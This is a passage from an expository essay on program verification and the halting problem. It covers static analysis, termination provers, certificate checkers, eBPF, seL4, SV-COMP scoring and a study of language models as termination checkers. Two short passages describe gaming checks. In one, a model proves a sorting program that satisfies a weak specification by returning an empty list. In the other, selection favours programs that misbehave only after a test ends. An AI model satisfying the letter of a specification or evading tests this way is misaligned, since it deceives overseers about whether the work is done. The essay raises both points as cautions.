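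This invariant proves that x is never −1, but the interval includes 7, so the analyser must report that x might be 7. An analyser that described x as "even", "odd" or "either" would find that x is always even and therefore never 7. But it couldn't answer questions about x's size, so designers must choose which descriptions to include.

Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, looks for violations within k steps. The tool creates k + 1 copies of the program's variables, one for each configuration. It then builds a formula that is true when the first copy is a possible start, each later copy follows from the one before, and at least one copy violates the requirement. A solver looks for values that make the formula true, and any it finds describe a run that violates the requirement. Unlike a single simulation, one formula covers every input, which means 2^128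 combinations for a program that reads two 64-bit numbers. But as with simulation, the result covers only the first k steps.

k-induction extends bounded model checking to unbounded runs. First, the tool checks that the first k configurations satisfy the requirement. Then it checks that whenever k configurations in a row satisfy the requirement, the next one does too. If both checks succeed, the requirement holds forever. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction, which fails for "x is not 7" because 5 leads to 7. A larger k does not help by itself. With k = 2, the sequence 3, 5 leads to 7, and with k = 3, the sequence 1, 3, 5 does. Since x is an integer, we can extend the sequence backwards forever through −1, −3 and so on, so the second check fails for every k.

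We can complete the proof by giving k-induction the invariant that interval analysis found. The invariant excludes negative values, so k = 4 is enough. The first four values are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and none of them is 7. Four consecutive values leading to 7 would have to start at −1, which is negative.

| Method | Is x ever 8? (yes) | Is x ever −1? (no) | Is x ever 7? (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals with widening | don't know | never | don't know |
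| Bounded model checking, 100 steps | yes, after 4 steps | don't know | don't know |
| k-induction | yes, after 4 steps | no proof for any k | no proof for any k |
| k-induction, given x ≥ 0 | yes, after 4 steps | never | never |

The success in the last row depends on x not wrapping around. If x is a 64-bit variable that returns to 0 after its largest value, the odd numbers form a cycle. The sequence 9, 11, 13 and so on then runs through every other odd number before it reaches 7, so k would have to be 2^63. The two-line proof that x is even still works unchanged.

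### How tools search for ranking functions

Tools that prove termination have to find a ranking function, and a single measure for a whole program can be complicated even when the program is simple. Terminator, a tool by Byron Cook and colleagues, looks for several simple measures instead. It searches for a stretch of one or more passes through the loop over which none of the measures found so far has fallen. If no such stretch exists, the loop always ends. If Terminator finds one, it tries to determine whether the program could repeat that stretch forever, which would be a real error. Otherwise, it looks for a measure that falls each time the stretch repeats, adds it to the list and starts again.

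For the loop with x and y, Terminator might first find the pass that lowers y and add y as a measure. It might then find the pass that lowers x and resets y, and add x as a measure. After that, it would find no more counterexamples, because any series of passes either lowers x or leaves x unchanged and lowers y.

Checking single passes is not enough. Suppose one pass of a loop subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y, and the next pass does the reverse. Every pass lowers either x or y, but the loop can go from (2, 2) to (1, 3) and back forever. Checking stretches of every length finds the problem, because neither x nor y is lower after two passes.

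Checking all stretches is enough because of Ramsey's theorem. Suppose that over every stretch either x or y falls, but that some run never ends. The theorem guarantees an infinite series of moments in that run where the same measure, x or y, is lower at the later moment of every pair. That measure would fall from each of these moments to the next, forever, which a whole number that never goes below 0 can't do.

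This search finds no ranking function for the loop that continues while x is not 7, because that loop never ends. A tool that also looks for proofs of non-termination can settle the case if it finds the invariant "x is even", and otherwise gives no answer. If we change the condition to "while x < 7", the measure 7 − x falls by 2 at each pass and is positive whenever the loop continues, so the tool can easily prove that the loop ends. *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011), an editorial in *Communications of the ACM*, credited Terminator with finding some very subtle termination errors in Microsoft software. It also pointed out that the method itself may run forever. The halting theorem implies that any method that never errs and never gives up must run forever on some programs.

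### How long the shortest proof can be

A fully written-out proof is a certificate, because a checker can confirm it line by line in finite time. Whether a proof exists is only semi-decidable, since a search through all possible texts never ends if there is no proof.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved that finding correct claims about a program is equivalent to checking proposed ones if the analyser has only finitely many possible claims to choose from. In that case, it could try them all. Finding claims can therefore be harder only when there are infinitely many possible claims, as there are with intervals.

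Every program that halts has a proof that it halts, because a record of its run is one, but that proof can be very long. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the theory of verification, considers the shortest proof of termination for each halting program of size n and takes the longest of these. It shows that no program can compute an upper bound on this length for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any program of size n halts by checking all proofs up to that bound. Proofs are therefore subject to the same limit that the busy beaver function places on simulation. For some programs of moderate size, even the shortest proof that they halt must be extremely long.

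### A safe program that a rulebook misses

A given system may have no proof of a true claim that something never happens. Any sound system of certificates has no certificate for infinitely many safe programs. Pérez-Acle's Proposition 3.10 shows that if the program that checks the certificates is n bits long, we can write down one of these safe programs in about n bits.

Let V be the program that checks certificates. It takes the code of a program and a possible certificate c, always stops, and accepts only if c proves that the program never deletes a certain file. We assume that V is sound, so it never accepts a certificate for a program that deletes the file. Now let q be this program, which can refer to its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem:

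```
for c = 0, 1, 2, …:
    if V accepts c as a certificate for q, delete the file
```

If V accepted a certificate for q, then q would eventually find it and delete the file, and V would have certified an unsafe program. Since V is sound, this never happens. So q searches forever and never deletes the file, which makes it safe, but V accepts no certificate for it. Apart from V, q contains only the search loop and the code for referring to itself, both of fixed length. In an unusual language where combining programs is inefficient, q could be much longer than V, but a program can still construct it. Similar constructions work for confidentiality and for the requirement to answer every input.

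As with the sound checkers of the first section, extending V to cover q produces a new checker with its own q. The proposition sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest safe program that a system fails to cover. It doesn't imply that the system covers every safe program below that limit.

In Simulation 5, Pérez-Acle built q for four simple certifiers. One approved programs whose text did not contain the forbidden operation, and another approved programs that halted within 1,000 steps without performing it. The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the added part of q was 938 to 949. None of the certifiers approved its q, and no q performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. For certifiers this small, most of q is the added part, so "about n bits" describes q well only when the certifier is much larger.

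Like any safe program, q has an invariant that excludes the deletion, which is the set of all configurations that q reaches. But to use this invariant, we would have to prove that the set contains no configuration in which q deletes the file, and that is the original question. q lacks an invariant with a description and a proof that it works that V would accept.

### The Collatz loop

The program q depends on the checker it defeats. The Collatz loop, which the busy beaver machine Antihydra resembles, is an ordinary program of three lines that has resisted every known method:

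```
while n > 1:
    if n is even, halve it
    otherwise replace n by 3n + 1
```

The loop ends for every number anyone has tried, and the Collatz conjecture is that it always does. n is not a ranking function, because it rises whenever it is odd. Starting from 27, n climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1.

If the conjecture is true, the number of passes left before n reaches 1 is a ranking function, because it falls by 1 at every pass. But this number is defined for every n only if the loop always ends, so using it in a proof would assume the conjecture. Nobody knows of a measure that we can define for every n and prove to fall without assuming that the loop ends.

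Pérez-Acle also ran a Collatz version of his Goldbach program, and it too passed every bounded test. This version could remain safe forever even if the Collatz conjecture were false, although he suggests that, like the Goldbach program, it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. A search can recognise a counterexample if its sequence returns to an earlier value without reaching 1. But if the sequence grows forever, no finite part of it would show that it never comes back down.

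## What do working verification tools give up?

Every working verification tool lacks at least one of four properties: soundness, completeness, guaranteed termination and generality, which is the ability to handle every program in a Turing-complete language. The halting theorem implies that no checker can have all four for a non-trivial semantic property. Nobody can yet prove that the Collatz loop always ends, but programmers still verify other loops every day, often with tools that always return an answer.

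A verification tool can handle some properties by giving up only the guarantee that it will stop. Simulation, for example, eventually confirms every program that halts on a given input, but runs forever on those that don't. Giving up that guarantee is not enough for a requirement like "never deletes the file", because no procedure confirms all the programs that comply and only those. Any tool for such a requirement will fail to confirm some compliant programs, approve some that violate it, or accept only a limited class of programs as input.

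### The programs a checker must accept

Missing some compliant programs matters only if somebody needs them. Pérez-Acle builds his Theorem 4 on this observation. Let P be the set of all programs that meet the requirement, and let O be the subset that the checker is obliged to accept. If A is the set of programs it does accept, the checker has done its job when

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

that is, when it accepts everything in O and nothing outside P. It may treat the programs in P but outside O however it likes.

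According to the theorem, a checker that always stops can achieve this exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. A checker that may run forever can achieve it exactly when some semi-decidable set A lies between them. This follows because the set a checker accepts is decidable or semi-decidable, depending on whether the checker always stops, and any procedure that decides or confirms membership of A can serve as the checker. If O is the whole of P, then A must equal P, which brings back the original question. Pérez-Acle credits that case to earlier work by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, and extends it by allowing a gap between O and P.

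In his deliberately tiny example, O contains only the two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise these programs from their text. They all return an answer, and none performs a forbidden operation or reveals a secret. A checker that accepts exactly these programs is therefore correct for all three of his requirements, even though none of the three is decidable.

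For some other choices of O, no checkable A exists. The reduction from the halting problem shows this when O includes every safe program of the form "run M on w, then delete the file", even if infinitely many other safe programs are optional.

The theorem does not show how to find a good A, and a simple one can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on toy programs with so few states that a computer can classify all of them exactly. A checker that rejects any program whose text contains the forbidden operation accepted 71.9 percent of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. The checker's wrong rejections come entirely from its crude test, not from undecidability. Much of the work on real tools goes into finding a larger A that can still be checked.

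### Restricting the language

Agda and Rocq are called total languages because they accept only functions that return a result on every input. They usually guarantee this by letting a function call itself only on a smaller part of its argument. A function that adds up a list, for instance, may call itself on the list without its first element. Lists are finite, so the calls must end, and the system can check the rule from the function's text. For other patterns of recursion, the programmer has to prove that some measure decreases with each call. The rule also keeps the logic consistent. A proof in these languages is a kind of program, so without the rule, a function that only calls itself could pass as a proof that 0 = 1.

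The price is that some programs which always halt are missing. One of them is the language's own interpreter. Suppose a total language contained a program I such that I(p, n) is the result of running program p on the number n. The language would then also contain the program

D(n) = I(n, n) + 1.

Let d be the code of D. On input d, D returns I(d, d) + 1. But I(d, d) is the result of running D on d, so this number would have to be one greater than itself. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because D runs forever on its own code. Every program in a total language halts, so a total language cannot contain I. A programmer also cannot define the Collatz loop in Rocq as an ordinary function that returns when n reaches 1, unless somebody proves the conjecture. Rocq does accept a version with an extra argument that limits the number of passes.

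The Linux kernel takes a similar approach to programs that users run inside it, for example to filter network traffic. A stray memory access or an endless loop there could bring down the whole machine, so users write these programs for a system called eBPF, and a verifier in the kernel checks each one before it runs. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each register can hold, much as interval analysis does. It rejects the program unless it can show that every memory access on every path is within bounds. It also limits how many instructions it will examine, counting an instruction again each time it reaches it on another path. Linux 5.2, released in 2019, raised that limit to one million.

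In the terms of Theorem 4, A is the set of programs that the verifier accepts. A is decidable because the verifier always stops, but it excludes safe programs that are too long or whose safety depends on a fact the verifier does not track. Programmers routinely rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it, often by adding a redundant check on an index. The verifier is also a large program, and even if its method is sound, bugs in its code can let unsafe programs through. Some of these bugs have allowed attackers to take over the kernel.

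### Bounding the run

Ethereum, a network of computers that run the same programs and must agree on the results, limits how much computation each run can use instead of restricting its programming language. Every instruction uses a certain amount of "gas", and whoever submits a transaction sets a limit on its gas. If the gas runs out, the network undoes the transaction's changes but keeps the fee. Every transaction therefore stops eventually, so nobody needs to predict whether a program halts. The network only has to solve the bounded halting problem, which is whether the program halts within its gas limit, and it does this by running the program. Timeouts limit ordinary software in the same way.

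A program that would have finished with slightly more gas fails in the same way as one that would have run forever. A program can also stop on time without doing its job. Suppose a contract pays all its customers by looping through a list of them. This works while the list is short, but once the list is so long that the loop needs more gas than any transaction may use, every attempt stops safely without paying anyone.

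### Asking the author for a proof

The host that runs a program can require the program's author to supply evidence that it is safe, instead of searching for that evidence itself. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this in 1996 under the name proof-carrying code. The host publishes its safety rules, and the author sends a program with a proof. The host computes a formula from the program's text. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rules, so the host checks that the proof establishes it. The host does not have to trust the author. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the host computes a different formula, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program obeys the rules too.

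Checking a proof always ends, so all the difficulty falls on the program's author, who must write the proof. Some safe programs have no proof in the host's system, but authors seldom write such programs by accident. Their main obstacle is the amount of work a proof takes.

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much work verification can take. Its developers reported in 2009 that they had proved its C code correct with respect to a mathematical specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle, or more than 20 for every line of C, and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and libraries. It implies, among other things, that every call to the kernel eventually finishes. The undecidability of halting did not prevent the proof, because the team only had to verify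 one program and could design it to make the proof manageable.

The 2009 report listed the proof's assumptions, which were that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, which removed the assumption about the compiler. Any such proof still depends on the specification, so a perfectly verified kernel may do something users would not want if the specification permits it.

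### Answering "unknown"

Most programs come without a proof, and their programmers don't intend to write one, so automatic tools look for invariants and ranking functions themselves. If they find none, they report "unknown". The Competition on Software Verification compares such tools every year, and each run may use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). In the termination category, a tool must determine whether a C program ends on all inputs.

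| Verdict | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "does not terminate" | +1, if a validator confirms the evidence | −16 |
| "unknown" | 0 | – |

Under this scoring, a verdict of "terminates" that is right with probability p earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 16/17, or about 94 percent. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same, provided the evidence always passes. A tool that is right nine times out of ten would score higher on average by giving no verdict.

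The results of SV-COMP (2026) cover 2,146 programs in this category, of which 1,346 terminate on all inputs and 800 do not. The maximum was 3,734 points.

| Tool | Points | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 90% |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 70% |
| AProVE | 2,077 | 56% |

Before weighting, PROTON earned 3,032 of 3,492 points, but this fraction is not the share of programs on which it scored. It lost at least one point for each program on which it failed to score, so it must have scored on at least 1,686 programs, or 78 percent. The exact figure could be much higher, because a tool loses two points for leaving a terminating program unsolved and far more for a wrong answer.

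The weighting gives the four subcategories equal importance regardless of size, which can magnify a few errors in a small subcategory. A tool called Graves-CPA finished with −994 points, although its unweighted total was 1,562. In the smallest subcategory, of 34 programs, it scored −115, which requires at least four wrong answers. The competition ran it without support from its developers, so its errors may have had simple causes.

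Some tools accept errors by design. Infer, a static analyser from Meta, looks for bugs in code that programmers are still working on. At that stage, a false warning wastes a few minutes of someone's time, and a missed bug leaves the programmer no worse off than before. In the SV-COMP verification competition, Infer scored −131,447 points out of a possible 23,331 in the category that asks whether a C program can reach a particular function. A tool that always answered "unknown" would have scored 0. Infer ran without its developers' support. The score is a poor guide to Infer's usefulness because the competition treats each error as a false guarantee, and Infer's users do not rely on it for guarantees.

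In the SV-COMP competition, a tool earns its point for "does not terminate" only if it supplies a witness, a description of an endless run that a separate program can check. A verdict of "terminates" is worth more points, but in 2026 it only had to match the known answer. Validators could already check termination witnesses, though the results did not affect the scores. SV-COMP plans to make this validation mandatory from 2027.

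### Language models as termination checkers

This gap in the rules matters for *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026), which tested five language models, as unofficial entrants, on the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of the 2025 competition. About 66 percent of these programs terminate on all inputs. The models had no verification tools and no special training. They all received the same prompt, which asked for a verdict, explained that wrong answers would lose points, and required a witness for every verdict of non-termination.

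The prompt included an example much like the program from the previous section that adds 2 to x forever:

```
x = any whole number
while x is even: add 2 to x
```

Its witness is a small graph. One path leads from the start of the program to the head of the loop. From there, a cycle assumes that x is even, adds 2 and returns to the head. The validator, here UAutomizer, checks that the program can follow the path and then repeat the cycle forever.

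Each model answered 20 times per program, and Sultan and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In the first, they picked one answer at random. In the second, they picked ten and accepted a verdict only if every answer that gave a verdict agreed; otherwise they recorded "unknown". They repeated the drawing 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Checker | Single answer | Ten answers in agreement | Correct "does not terminate" verdicts with a valid witness |
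|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |
| PROTON | 3,685 | – | – |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – | – |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – | – |

The maximum score was 4,079. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON. Both models are from an earlier generation, dating from 2025, so their scores don't show the limit of what language models can do.

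Voting helped because it turned doubtful verdicts into "unknown". Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points by answering "unknown" on 23 percent of the programs. GPT-5's answers conflicted on only 3 percent, so it had less to gain. The models improved their scores by giving up completeness, which conventional tools also give up.

Single verdicts were also accurate when judged without the competition's penalties. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect checker, combines the share of a checker's verdicts of one kind that are right with the share of programs of that kind that it finds. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for termination and 0.97 for non-termination, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 0.73 and 0.49.

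The witnesses were much worse. Even GPT-5 produced a valid one for only about two in five of its correct verdicts of non-termination. Most witnesses were well-formed graphs that UAutomizer rejected because of their content. Formatting errors were rare except in CWM's outputs, where they affected about a quarter. The true rate of valid witnesses may be somewhat higher, since the study used only one validator, while the official competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it.

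A checker can score well with few valid witnesses because most of the points require none. About 1,527 of the programs terminate, so a checker that recognised all of them and answered "unknown" for the rest would earn 3,054 of 3,855 unweighted points, or 79 percent. The high scores are good evidence that the models can recognise which programs terminate, but the competition did not require proofs of termination.

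All five models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged 4,422 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while those it wrongly judged to terminate averaged 13,492. Programs for which it produced valid witnesses averaged 4,874 tokens, compared with 10,356 for those whose witnesses were rejected. GPT-5 failed on 15 percent of programs with several threads running at once, but made almost no errors in the groups devoted to loops, arrays and recursion. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, and Sultan and colleagues do not claim that it causes the errors.

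The programs and their correct answers are public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because the models did worse on long programs, gave many invalid witnesses, and did no worse on another set of programs when variables and functions were renamed. These arguments are reasonable, but a model that had memorised only some of the answers could show the same pattern. New programs would be a better test. The comparison with conventional tools also does not account for computing resources, since the tools had 15 minutes of processor time and the models produced many answers on far more expensive hardware.

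### Why a right verdict is not enough

Benchmark programs have known answers, so researchers can measure how often a checker is right, but someone checking a new program has only the verdict. Without a certificate, the best reason to believe that verdict is the checker's record on other programs, which is informative only if the new program resembles them. The new program may be longer than most of them, or an attacker may have written it to deceive this particular checker. Pérez-Acle points out that a learned classifier, like any other fast checker, must err or abstain on some program of about its own size.

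A certificate removes this dependence on the record. If a validator confirms that a program can enter an endless cycle, it doesn't matter whether UAutomizer, GPT-5 or a lucky guess produced the cycle. We only need to trust the validator, which is usually much simpler than the program that found the evidence and does the same job every time.

A model can analyze a program correctly and still have difficulty writing a certificate in an unfamiliar format, so Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler one. They asked models for the exact condition on the inputs under which a program runs forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right condition in 87 percent of its attempts, compared with 80 percent for valid graphs. On 40 programs whose conditions involved squares or products, it was right 77 percent of the time. Its mistakes there were mainly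 leaving out a check made before the loop or covering only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

These conditions are easier to read than graphs, but they are not certificates. The study graded each one by using a solver to compare it with an answer people had worked out in advance. A new program has no such answer, so someone would still have to prove that the program runs forever whenever the condition holds.

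Language models can also supply that kind of proof. Sultan and colleagues mention earlier research in which models proposed ranking functions, and they recommend pairing models with proof checkers. If a model's suggestion is wrong, the checker rejects it and the model can try again. The proof about the 215-state machine is an example of this pairing, since Claude helped formalise it and Rocq checked it.

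If models make such proofs easy to produce, many more programmers could attach them to their programs, and a project like seL4 might no longer need decades of human labour. People would still have to read the statement being proved. Suppose a model must write a sorting program and prove it correct, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof checker will accept the proof. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

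## How often do ordinary programs meet the limit?

The halting theorem guarantees that every checker fails on infinitely many programs, but not that anyone will come across them. Tools already solve most of the termination problems in SV-COMP, so the failures might be confined to rare, contrived cases. These could be a tiny share of all programs, just as only one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million is a square, even though there are infinitely many squares. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) surveys attempts to determine how common the failures are.

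To make "most programs" precise, we can fix a way of writing programs, work out the share of programs of size n that a checker gets right, and see whether this share approaches 1 as n grows. If it does, the checker decides halting for almost all programs. Whether any checker can do this depends heavily on how we write the programs.

### A model in which almost every case is easy

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that such a checker exists for one common kind of Turing machine, a result they first published in 2006. Their machines have n states, a separate halt state, two symbols, and a tape with no right end. The head starts at the left end of the tape, and the run ends if the head falls off that end. The checker runs the machine on a blank tape for at most n steps. It answers "halts" if the machine reaches the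 halt state and "does not halt" if the head falls off. It gives up if the machine repeats a state before either happens. As n grows, the share of machines on which it gives up approaches 0.

When a machine's rules are chosen at random, the next rule is equally likely to move the head left or right each time the machine enters a new state. A machine with many states rarely returns to an earlier one during its first few steps, so its head moves as if by coin flips. A theorem of George Pólya implies that a head moving this way eventually falls off the end of the tape with probability 1. Half of such heads fall off at the first step, and about 92 percent do so within 100 steps.

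The share of machines that the checker settles approaches 100 percent slowly as the number of states grows. By a rough calculation, it is about 92 percent for machines with 10,000 states and reaches 99 percent only for machines with about 46 million.

Almost all the machines the checker settles fall off the tape before doing anything interesting. Almost every machine therefore halts if we count falling off as halting, and almost none does otherwise. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result", because the theorem holds for a reason that has little to do with how hard it is to decide whether a machine halts.

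The proof fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, like the one busy beaver machines use, because the head has no edge to fall off. On such a tape, Hamkins and Miasnikov can settle only the machines with no rule that leads to the halt state. These make up (n/(n + 1))^(2n) of the machines with n states, a share that approaches 1/e², or about 13.5 percent, as n grows. Whether some checker can settle almost all two-way machines was still an open question in Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen's *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015).

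The same problem affects programming languages. Most strings of characters are not valid C++ programs, so if we count an invalid program as one that does nothing, nearly every program is trivial. Valmari also describes a variant of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Adding spaces converts any C++ program to this variant, so the variant is as powerful as C++, but almost all its programs halt immediately.

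### Languages in which the failures remain

To exclude such tricks, we can require the language to be optimal, meaning that it needs at most a fixed number of extra bits to match any other language V. If an n-bit V program can print some output, a program of at most n + c bits in the optimal language can print it too, where c depends only on V. One way to achieve this is to let programs start with an interpreter for V, followed by the V program itself.

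Bienvenu and colleagues show that in an optimal language, no checker's share of failures can approach 0. Their proof uses H, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. If we knew H, we could run all these programs in parallel until H of them had halted, and conclude that the rest never would. We would then know everything these programs can print, and could print something else. A program that does this must be longer than n bits, so describing H takes about n bits, even if we already know n.

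Suppose a checker is wrong about at most one program in 2^d. The number of programs it classifies as halting then differs from H by at most about 2^(n−d), and the difference takes only about n − d bits to write down. The checker and this correction together describe H, and the checker's length does not grow with n. If d could be arbitrarily large, this description would be shorter than any description of H can be. So d has an upper limit, and the share of programs the checker gets wrong stays above some positive number for all large n.

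That number may differ from one checker to another, but there is also a single positive number, depending only on the language, that every checker's share of failures exceeds at infinitely many sizes. This also holds for checkers that flip coins. The theorems do not give the size of the number, which could be very small. However, for any target above zero, some checker keeps its share of failures below the target at infinitely many sizes. Even the share of programs that halt does not converge to a fixed value as n grows.

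According to Valmari's survey, Nancy Lynch proved a similar result in 1974 for checkers that may answer "don't know", and Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler proved one in 2005 for checkers that always answer yes or no. The 2005 result assumes that for every program, the programs that compute the same thing make up at least a fixed share of all programs at every large size.

Under this assumption, we can use the contrary program G from the first section, which does the opposite of what a checker predicts a program will do when run on its own code. The checker also fails on any program that halts on exactly the same inputs as G, when that program is run on its own code. Such programs make up at least a fixed share of all large programs, so the checker fails on at least that share.

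Valmari could not determine whether C++ meets this condition. Adding comments or unused text strings to a C++ program produces many equivalent programs, but apparently not enough to make up a fixed share.

### Do programs halt early or never?

If a program has been running for a very long time, it may seem unlikely that it will ever halt. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, try to turn this intuition into a theorem. Suppose a program of N bits halts after exactly t steps. A program only c bits longer can then print t, by running the first program and counting its steps. So t has a description of about N + c bits, however large it is. But most large numbers have no description much shorter than their own digits. Calude and Stay show that after

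2^(2N+2c+1)

steps, an N-bit program can halt only at one of the rare times that have an unusually short description. For N = 10 and c = 2, this threshold is 2^25, or about 34 million steps.

However, a small share of the possible times does not imply a small share of programs. There are only 2^N programs of N bits, so they have at most 2^N halting times, a vanishing share of the infinitely many possible times. To obtain a probability of halting, Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times. They can then compute, for any k, a time after which the probability that a program still running will halt is below 2^−k. But any probability distribution gives little weight to very late times, so this conclusion comes mostly from the assumption, as Valmari also points out.

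Without the assumption, we can use the theorem of Bienvenu and colleagues. A checker could run each N-bit program up to the threshold and answer "never halts" if the program is still running. It would be wrong only about programs that halt later. By the theorem, in an optimal language its share of errors stays above some positive number as N grows, so at least that share of programs halt after the threshold. That share may be small, so "most programs stop quickly or never halt" could still be true.

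Bienvenu and colleagues also estimate how long we would need to wait until at most one program in 2^k is still running but due to halt later. The wait is roughly the running time of the longest-running halting program of k bits. This is a version of the busy beaver function, so it grows faster than any computable function of k.

*Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021) describes later work in which Calude and Dumitrescu estimated the distribution from observed running times instead of assuming one. This is more realistic, but the sample includes only programs that halted during the observation period, so we cannot infer from it how many of the others will halt much later.

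The threshold is also useless in practice for most interesting programs, as Calude and Stay acknowledge. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits on the machine they consider, which puts the threshold above 2^6,969 steps. The threshold depends on the choice of machine, too. We could design a universal machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis. That program's threshold would be tiny, but we would have learned nothing about the hypothesis.

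### What a short test misses in random programs

Pérez-Acle measured how often a bounded test fails on random programs. In his Simulation 2, he generated 200,000 programs for a simple three-register machine at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent of these 2.2 million programs ever performed the forbidden operation. He then checked how many of these unsafe programs each test would permit.

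A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2 percent of those with 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent and a 32-step test 0.2 percent. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Half of the unsafe programs at each length had misbehaved by about the sixth step, and the slowest of all took 123 steps.

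Unsafe programs are so rare in this sample that overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a checker works. Even at 24 instructions, the 8-step test wrongly permitted fewer than 0.6 percent of all programs, but a checker that permitted every program would have been correct about 98 percent of the time.

Pérez-Acle classified a program only if it halted, repeated a configuration, or could be settled by some other sound method. He left the rest out rather than assume they were safe because they had run for a long time without misbehaving. This avoids wrong labels, but it may make long tests look better than they are, because programs that misbehave only after a very long run are more likely to be left out.

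Longer tests did not remove all the errors for confidentiality, the requirement that a program publish the same values whatever the secret bit is. The test runs the program once with each value of the bit and compares what the two runs have published when time runs out. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of compliant programs, depending on program length. The test rejected 5,433 compliant programs after 1,024 steps and 5,434 after 4,096.

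Each of these programs publishes the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. Suppose one run publishes a 0 every two steps and the other every three. After 12 steps, the first has published six values and the second four, so the test reports a leak, and running it longer only widens the gap.

Random programs are a poor model of the software people write. Programmers choose instructions deliberately, and they often intend loops to run for a long time. A program that deletes old files every thirty days may run for billions of steps before its first deletion. Pérez-Acle notes that a different way of generating programs would give different error rates, and that his simulations are not evidence of how deployed systems behave.

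The results are even weaker evidence about programs selected for passing the test. Suppose we generate millions of programs, discard those that fail a 128-step test, and keep the remaining ones that score best on some task. If performing the forbidden operation improves the score, this process favours programs that perform it after step 128, even if they were rare at the start and nobody designed them to evade the test.

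### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A checker could also estimate the probability that a program halts and revise the estimate as it learns more. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in this way, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account.

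Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 percent. Every day, the reasoner sets new prices while a separate program keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computable logical inductor exists, and that this condition alone has several consequences for halting.

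Suppose an efficient procedure writes down one program per day, and all of them halt. A logical inductor's price for "today's program halts" then approaches $1, even if the programs take far too long to run. If the price stayed well below $1 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by buying a share on each of those days and waiting for the program to halt. A reasoner that expected every program to halt would also pass this test, so the result is useful only because logical inductors also learn about programs that run forever. If every program in the sequence provably runs forever, the price approaches $0.

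Some programs run forever although the reasoner's axioms cannot prove it, such as the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, assuming ZF is consistent. A logical inductor learns not to expect these programs to halt within any computable time limit. For any computable function f and any sequence of programs that all run forever, the probability it assigns on day n to "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n grows. Running program n for f(n) steps settles the question, and the axioms can prove the result, so a trader who bets against halting within that time is eventually paid. A bet that the program never halts might never be settled, and the inductor's probability that such a program halts at some point stays above 0 even in the limit.

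None of this lets us decide halting. The theorems describe how prices change as the days go on, but they don't establish when a particular price has become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on the speed of learning are poor and that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently. The results also concern sequences in which every program halts or every program runs forever, and when we are given a single program, we don't know which kind of sequence it belongs to.

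We can't reliably turn the prices into verdicts by, for instance, answering "halts" on day n whenever the price is at least 50 cents. For each day n, we can write a program that computes the price of its own halting on that day, then loops forever if the price is at least 50 cents and halts if it is lower, so the verdict is always wrong. By a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues about statements that refer to their own probability, the logical inductor's prices for these programs approach 50 cents, which expresses uncertainty about whether they halt.

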